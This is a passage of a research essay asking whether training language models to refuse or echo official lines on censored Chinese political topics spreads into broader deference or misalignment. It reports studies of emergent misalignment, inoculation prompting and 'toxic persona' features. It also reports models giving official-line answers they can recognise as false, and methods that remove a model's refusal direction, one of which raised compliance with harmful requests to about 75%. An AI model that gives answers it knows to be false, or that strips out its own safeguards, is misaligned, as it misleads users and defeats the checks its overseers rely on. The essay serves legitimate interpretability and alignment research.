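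The last character is a service that follows the law of the country where it operates and says so. It might reply, "The law here does not allow this service to discuss that". This implies nothing about who is right, so the service would side with the trial. But it might still become too ready to obey laws, including bad ones. Gemini's refusal to criticise the king of Thailand for a user in Australia shows how such a habit could extend to places where the law doesn't apply.

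The factor analysis by Hunter and colleagues gives some support to this last combination. Across their trained models, rule-based ethics tended to rise and fall with honesty and cooperation, whereas sycophancy went with narcissism and power-seeking. A rule-following character therefore fits the pattern better if it is honest than if it distorts the truth. But rule-based ethics is a view about right and wrong, not obedience to whoever is in charge. The analysis did not include the trait nearest to rule deference, which is strict adherence to procedure even in apparent exceptions.

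A real training set would probably mix refusals, deflections and answers that repeat an official line. A model trained on it might average the characters these responses suggest, switch between them depending on the prompt, or learn to be an ordinary assistant that treats certain subjects differently. The last outcome is the narrow solution, and the persona argument alone doesn't let us predict when training will produce it.

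### Stating the reason during training

If a stated reason stops insecure code from implying malice, as the control with the teacher suggests, a stated reason might also stop a refusal from implying loyalty to the state. This remedy would be a form of inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour, or an explanation of it, to the training prompts and removes that text when people use the model.

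The experiments on insecure code added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. An ordinary assistant given this instruction would write the same flawed code as a malicious one, so the flaws were no longer evidence of a malicious character, and r is close to 1. Emergent misalignment fell sharply on tests without the instruction. Anthropic has used the method in training production models.

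However, prompts can still bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructions such as "You are evil" do so easily, and that "You write insecure code" does so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction to be a truth-seeking AI could do it. When they inoculated models against the Hitler persona, most of the models rarely or never gave Hitler's name without a system prompt, but the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. In another experiment, the original prompt produced 11.6% misaligned replies after GPT-4.1 was trained on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% after it was trained on another model's outputs.

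Inoculation is meant to make the trained behaviour disappear when the prompt is absent, but a developer who must comply with a law wants the content restriction to stay. The developer could keep the explanation for users in that country, with a system prompt such as "Local law requires this service to decline questions about the events of 1989", and remove it elsewhere. This might produce a model that is unrestricted by default, but the prompt could also trigger any wider deference that the model had learned.

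According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), earlier research found that an inoculation prompt is more effective when it elicits the behaviour more strongly before training. A legal notice should therefore work best on a model that already follows it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), models trained on harmful advice became less misaligned when only the flawed examples carried the inoculation prompt and the clean ones had varied, neutral prompts. A developer could copy this by attaching the legal notice only to the restricted questions.

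The reason for a refusal could also go in the reply, where it remains when people use the model. Marks and colleagues discuss a comparable case, a stock answer about a model's emotions that ends with "I was trained to give this response when asked". A refusal that openly states its reason would be honest, would show the user where the gap is, and would be the reply most likely to suggest a service obeying the law. This approach changes the behaviour rather than the prompt, so it is not strictly inoculation, and the experiments above do not show that it would reduce the spread.

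It also helps little with answers that state a government's official line. "The law requires me to say that Taiwan is a province of China" attributes the claim properly, but a government that wants people to believe the claim is unlikely to approve that wording.

### Weak points of the analogy

Most of the training sets in these experiments contain things an ordinary assistant would almost never say, such as poisonous recipes, hidden security flaws or facts from Hitler's life. That makes them strong evidence of an unusual character. But every major developer trains its models to decline some requests. Training a model to refuse one more subject may imply very little about its character, so r would be close to 1 for a plain refusal. Answers that repeat an official line are more unusual, at least from a model that learned a different account in pretraining.

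Refusing to discuss a massacre is also less closely tied to any single trait than giving bad advice is. Bad advice from a doctor or a mountain guide suggests recklessness, but a refusal to discuss 1989 could come from fear, loyalty, tact, obedience to the law or ignorance. Training on such refusals could therefore push the model slightly toward several of these traits without moving it far toward any of them.

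Emergent misalignment is inconsistent. Even GPT-4o, which wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, answered most of the unrelated questions normally. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on seemingly minor properties of the data. In its first experiments, a few good examples appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in reply length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models became vulnerable to repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

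Researchers also disagree about whether shorter training avoids misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million replies, concludes that misalignment appears late, so a developer can stop once the model has learned the task and before it becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues saw task learning and misalignment develop too closely together in a Qwen model for early stopping to be a simple fix. If *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is right, moderate training on a restricted subject might have no broad effect, while a developer who trained repeatedly until the model passed a 95% refusal test would run a greater risk.

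Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: a harmful persona already present in the model, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process. Only the first two suggest that censorship data should teach a model a character. If the training process is mainly responsible, the four characters above are a poor guide to the effects of censorship training.

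Hunter and colleagues trained models on neutral examples designed to teach no trait, and Qwen3.5-9B's traits still shifted about half as much as a trait typically did when training targeted a different one. The model became slightly less caring towards users and refused fewer harmful requests. Much of this drift was back towards the model's state before its developer fine-tuned it. A small rise in deference after training a model to avoid specific topics could be the same kind of drift, unless a matched control shows otherwise.

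## Evidence from inside the models

Training a model to avoid a topic is more likely to change how far it trusts officials if the model uses the same internal components for both, because adjusting them for one purpose would disturb the other. If the components are separate, a model could learn to refuse questions about 1989 and still judge a drug trial as well as before. No study appears to have compared the components used for refusal with those used for deference to sources. Several have compared refusal with political sensitivity or with false answers, which at least shows how closely a model's refusals are linked to other behaviour.

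### Finding a direction

Kumar and Chopra used a method that researchers had applied to refusal two years earlier, and found separate directions for agreeing with sources and for agreeing with users.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

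r = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests).

To test whether r controls refusal, they changed the activations x while the model was running. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length 1, the two changes are

adding: x′ = x + r

removing: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). Adding r to the activations (1, 4) gives (3, 4), so the first number now matches the average for harmful requests. Removing the direction from (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Neither operation changes the second number.

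Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When the researchers forced Google's Gemma 7B to refuse a request for the benefits of yoga by adding the direction, it justified the refusal with the dubious claim that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This is a single reply, but it illustrates how refusing could make a model less accurate without making it defer more to others.

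Editing a model's weights can permanently remove the direction that controls refusal. People edited Qwen models this way, and the models still gave pro-government answers, so that direction seems to contribute little to those answers.

### Many kinds of refusal, one effect

A single direction is too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that involved hate speech or crime, were incomplete, or were beyond the model's abilities. In a Gemma model, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

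Adding any of the directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

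Different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a core, and each kind also has parts of its own. Training on political refusals alone may have strengthened that core, which could explain why López-Ávila and colleagues' Qwen3-8B refused so many harmless prompts afterward.

Making a model more likely to refuse need not change how it judges a request. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Some prompts that trick a model into complying suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Similarly, a model might still represent a trial as strong evidence after its tendency to refuse has changed.

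### Political refusals and safety refusals

None of the 11 kinds of refusal was political censorship, which *Refusal Steering* covers. The researchers computed a direction largely from prompts about Chinese politics and subtracted it from three Qwen models. If political and safety refusals were separate, the models would then discuss Chinese politics more freely but still refuse dangerous requests.

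| Qwen model | Refused, Chinese politics: before → after | Refused, harmful requests: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The researchers suggest that the large model distinguishes between the two kinds of refusal, while the small ones merge them. But the apparent overlap depends partly on how researchers compute the direction. When they used a plain difference of averages from a smaller set of prompts, the large model's refusal of harmful requests also fell, to 81%.

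Removing political refusals barely changed the large model's score on health questions (75.1% to 75.3%), but its engineering score fell from 76.9% to 67.7%. The health result is mildly reassuring for the user with the ministry's statement and the drug trial, but exam questions don't require a model to choose between an official and the evidence.

The experiment that reached 72% refusal of political prompts added this same direction to the large model. Its test questions were about politics outside China, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Adding the direction at a lower strength raised refusals from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general prompts. A direction computed largely from Chinese subjects can therefore control whether the model refuses questions about British ones, so training a model to avoid topics about China could plausibly make it avoid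 politics elsewhere.

All of these percentages come from an AI judge that also counted deflections and answers that repeated the official line as refusals. The direction may mix these three behaviors. AI judges can also be unreliable on this subject. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

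Frank's own experiments suggest that the overlap varies by developer. He computed a political direction by taking the model's average representation of sensitive Chinese subjects and subtracting its average for comparable subjects elsewhere. He computed a safety direction from harmful and harmless requests. The two directions were almost at right angles in models from three developers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05, but nearly coincided early in processing in a fourth developer's model, at 0.93. Training on political refusals might therefore disturb safety refusals in one developer's model but not another's. However, Frank's political direction distinguishes between subjects rather than between refusals and answers. Two requests could have quite different representations at first and still trigger the same refusal mechanism later.

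Frank also removed the political direction from four models, and three of them then gave accurate answers about the censored subjects. The fourth made things up 72% of the time, for example by describing the wrong historical event. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship.

Another possible explanation is that the intervention was strong enough to damage the model's recall of facts. Frank multiplied the amount he removed by a factor α. In tests on Qwen3-8B, refusals persisted at α = 2 and had disappeared by α = 8. Since α = 1 already removes the whole component at that layer, α = 8 leaves a component seven times as large as the original, pointing the opposite way. A change that large can still show that a direction influences refusals.

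### Skipping the reasoning

Some censored models have a second mechanism, which affects whether they reason at all. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) computed a refusal direction for eight ordinary chat models. In six of them, adding this direction raised the probability of refusing everyday instructions from at most 3% to at least 93%. The researchers then examined small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

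The 7-billion-parameter version skipped its reasoning on 75% of prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, but on only 5% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. On about 44% of the sensitive prompts, it skipped the reasoning and answered without a standard refusal phrase. These answers often followed the government's position.

Cyberey and Evans found a direction for this too. When such a model begins to reason, it either writes a single line break and continues, or writes a blank line and stops. To find the direction, they weighted each prompt's activations by the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens. Subtracting it restored the reasoning and changed the answers. As they subtracted more of it, the answers about Taiwan moved from the one-China position to an acknowledgement that the question is complicated, and then to a statement that Taiwan is an independent nation.

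This mechanism would affect the drug question only if it also operated outside the restricted subjects. The model rarely skipped its reasoning on harmless prompts, so the mechanism seems closely tied to sensitive subjects. But those prompts were everyday instructions, and the model might treat a dispute involving a government more like a sensitive subject.

### Falsehoods that the models can recognise

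A censored model that gives the official line might represent it as true or as false, and only the first would resemble source deference. Casademunt and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To score the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and had another model check those facts.

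They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In each pair of training examples, the model made the same statement, such as "the blue whale is the largest mammal", once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The probe learned to tell the two cases apart. It could also distinguish false from true answers about the censored subjects, even though its training data had nothing to do with China.

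Probes need this kind of test on unfamiliar data. Frank trained one on 48 prompts and it separated political from other prompts perfectly, but so did a probe trained on shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and so few prompts, some combination of them will separate almost any two groups. In a harder test, Frank's probe identified sensitive subjects absent from its training data with 94% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model. Casademunt and colleagues' probe had to generalise much further, from whales to Falun Gong.

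A simpler method worked at least as well. The researchers showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The results were nearly as good as an uncensored model's. Of the four characters described earlier, these models look more like the liar or the cautious employee than the loyal official, since they can tell that the official line is false. The user with the drug trial also asks the model to judge a text, which is the task that censorship damaged least in this study.

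The researchers chose questions on which the models had relevant knowledge, so the result may not hold where a model has read only the official account. They also did not attribute the false answers to a government, and a model that recognises an unattributed statement as false might still accept it from a ministry.

### Transfer from general honesty to censored subjects

Casademunt and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest about the censored subjects without training on those subjects. Their training examples included confessions to an earlier deception and honest replies given after an instruction to deceive. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%.

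Part of the gain may come from further training of any kind. Training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies, also made the answers more truthful, though less so than the honesty data did, perhaps because it weakened the censorship. But when DeepSeek wrote the replies to the same questions, honesty on the censored subjects fell.

These results show that a general habit can transfer to a narrow set of subjects. The question about topic avoidance is whether training on a few subjects changes a model's general habits, which these results don't establish. Training a model to be honest about everything includes honesty about Tiananmen, but a model trained to give false answers about Tiananmen can treat that subject as an exception. A researcher could test for the broader effect by training an uncensored model on the false answers about the 12 subjects, then using the same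 probe on its answers about medicine.

Tam's study of Llama 3.1 8B is further evidence that training can change what a model writes without erasing what it represents. Tam built a partisan direction from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and scored 84 prompts along it. The scores spanned 1.75 units before alignment training and 0.40 afterwards. Tam then pushed both versions of the model along narrower political features. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric and given the start of a sentence about federal diversity programmes, the earlier version called the programmes "a joke", while the aligned version described them neutrally.

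Tam concludes that alignment training disconnected the partisan structure from the output. One supporting result is that the push moved both versions' partisan scores by exactly the same amount, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a fixed vector always changes a dot product by a fixed amount. An earlier experiment gives better support, because pushing the aligned version along the whole partisan direction did make it write more partisan text. If restrictions work similarly, a censored model could still be able to weigh a trial but not use that ability in its answers.

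### Refusal and factual errors

One study does link refusal to false answers. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues trained a very small adapter for Llama-3-8B on wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used the adapter to get a direction for false answers, then pushed the model the opposite way.

| Push away from false answers | TruthfulQA accuracy | Successful harmful requests |
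|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Researchers disabled a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) one at a time and found that some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. Suppressing the 20 heads with the greatest overlap between these two roles made the model comply with more harmful requests.

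If refusals and false answers share heads, training a model to refuse might strengthen those heads and make it less accurate on unrelated subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the model refused less after they made it more truthful. However, a strong intervention might weaken refusals whatever its direction, so a useful control would be an intervention of the same size in a random direction.

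Even if refusal training did cause errors, they would lower accuracy without necessarily raising D, so they would not amount to source deference.

### Features for a character

Some evidence from inside models supports the argument that training changes a model's character, at least for malicious characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each of the model's activations down into a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million.

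The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning and added each one to the original model. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens characters that the model learned in pretraining, which is close to the persona argument.

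The toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase them. A change in character can therefore worsen one behaviour without affecting another, so a model that picked up a loyal official's trust in ministries would not necessarily pick up his other traits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature made as many as 62% of replies misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

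The same method could test the persona argument about censorship. If training on official-line answers strengthens the character of a loyal official, the features whose activity rises should be most active on communiqués, press releases and state news. Adding those features to an unrestricted model should make its answers agree with the ministry rather than the trial. The method might also detect a change too small for behavioural tests. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. No one appears to have applied the method to a model trained to avoid political topics.

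### What similar directions do not prove

Cosine similarity between directions is a poor guide to what they do. In the experiments above, Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions had similarities of at least 0.90, yet removing them had different effects. Joad and colleagues got nearly the same effect from adding refusal directions that were much less alike. A similarity of 0.9 between the directions for refusal and source deference would therefore not be enough to conclude that training one behaviour must change the other.

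Subtracting two averages keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, so a direction can also capture something other than what its name suggests. Tam's partisan direction, which came from a trained classifier, had a related problem. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the feature that contributed most to the aligned model's score reflected formal writing with numbered lists, which was more common among the Republican tweets. Directions for refusal and deference might look alike because refusals and official statements are both formal.

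Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations gives better evidence than measuring its angle to the deference direction, but removal can also change the deference component. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of c, removing some amount along the first also removes c times that amount along the second. With c = 0.9, removing 2 units of refusal removes 1.8 units along the deference direction. A fall in deference after this intervention might therefore mean only that the intervention could not change one without the other.

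Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it does not have to move the model along any direction that researchers have found. Even if two behaviours share components in a finished model, further training could change one by adjusting components that the other does not use. Training could also link behaviours that were originally separate, if the examples always show them together. Answers that follow an official line, for example, might always combine avoidance of a topic with trust in the state.
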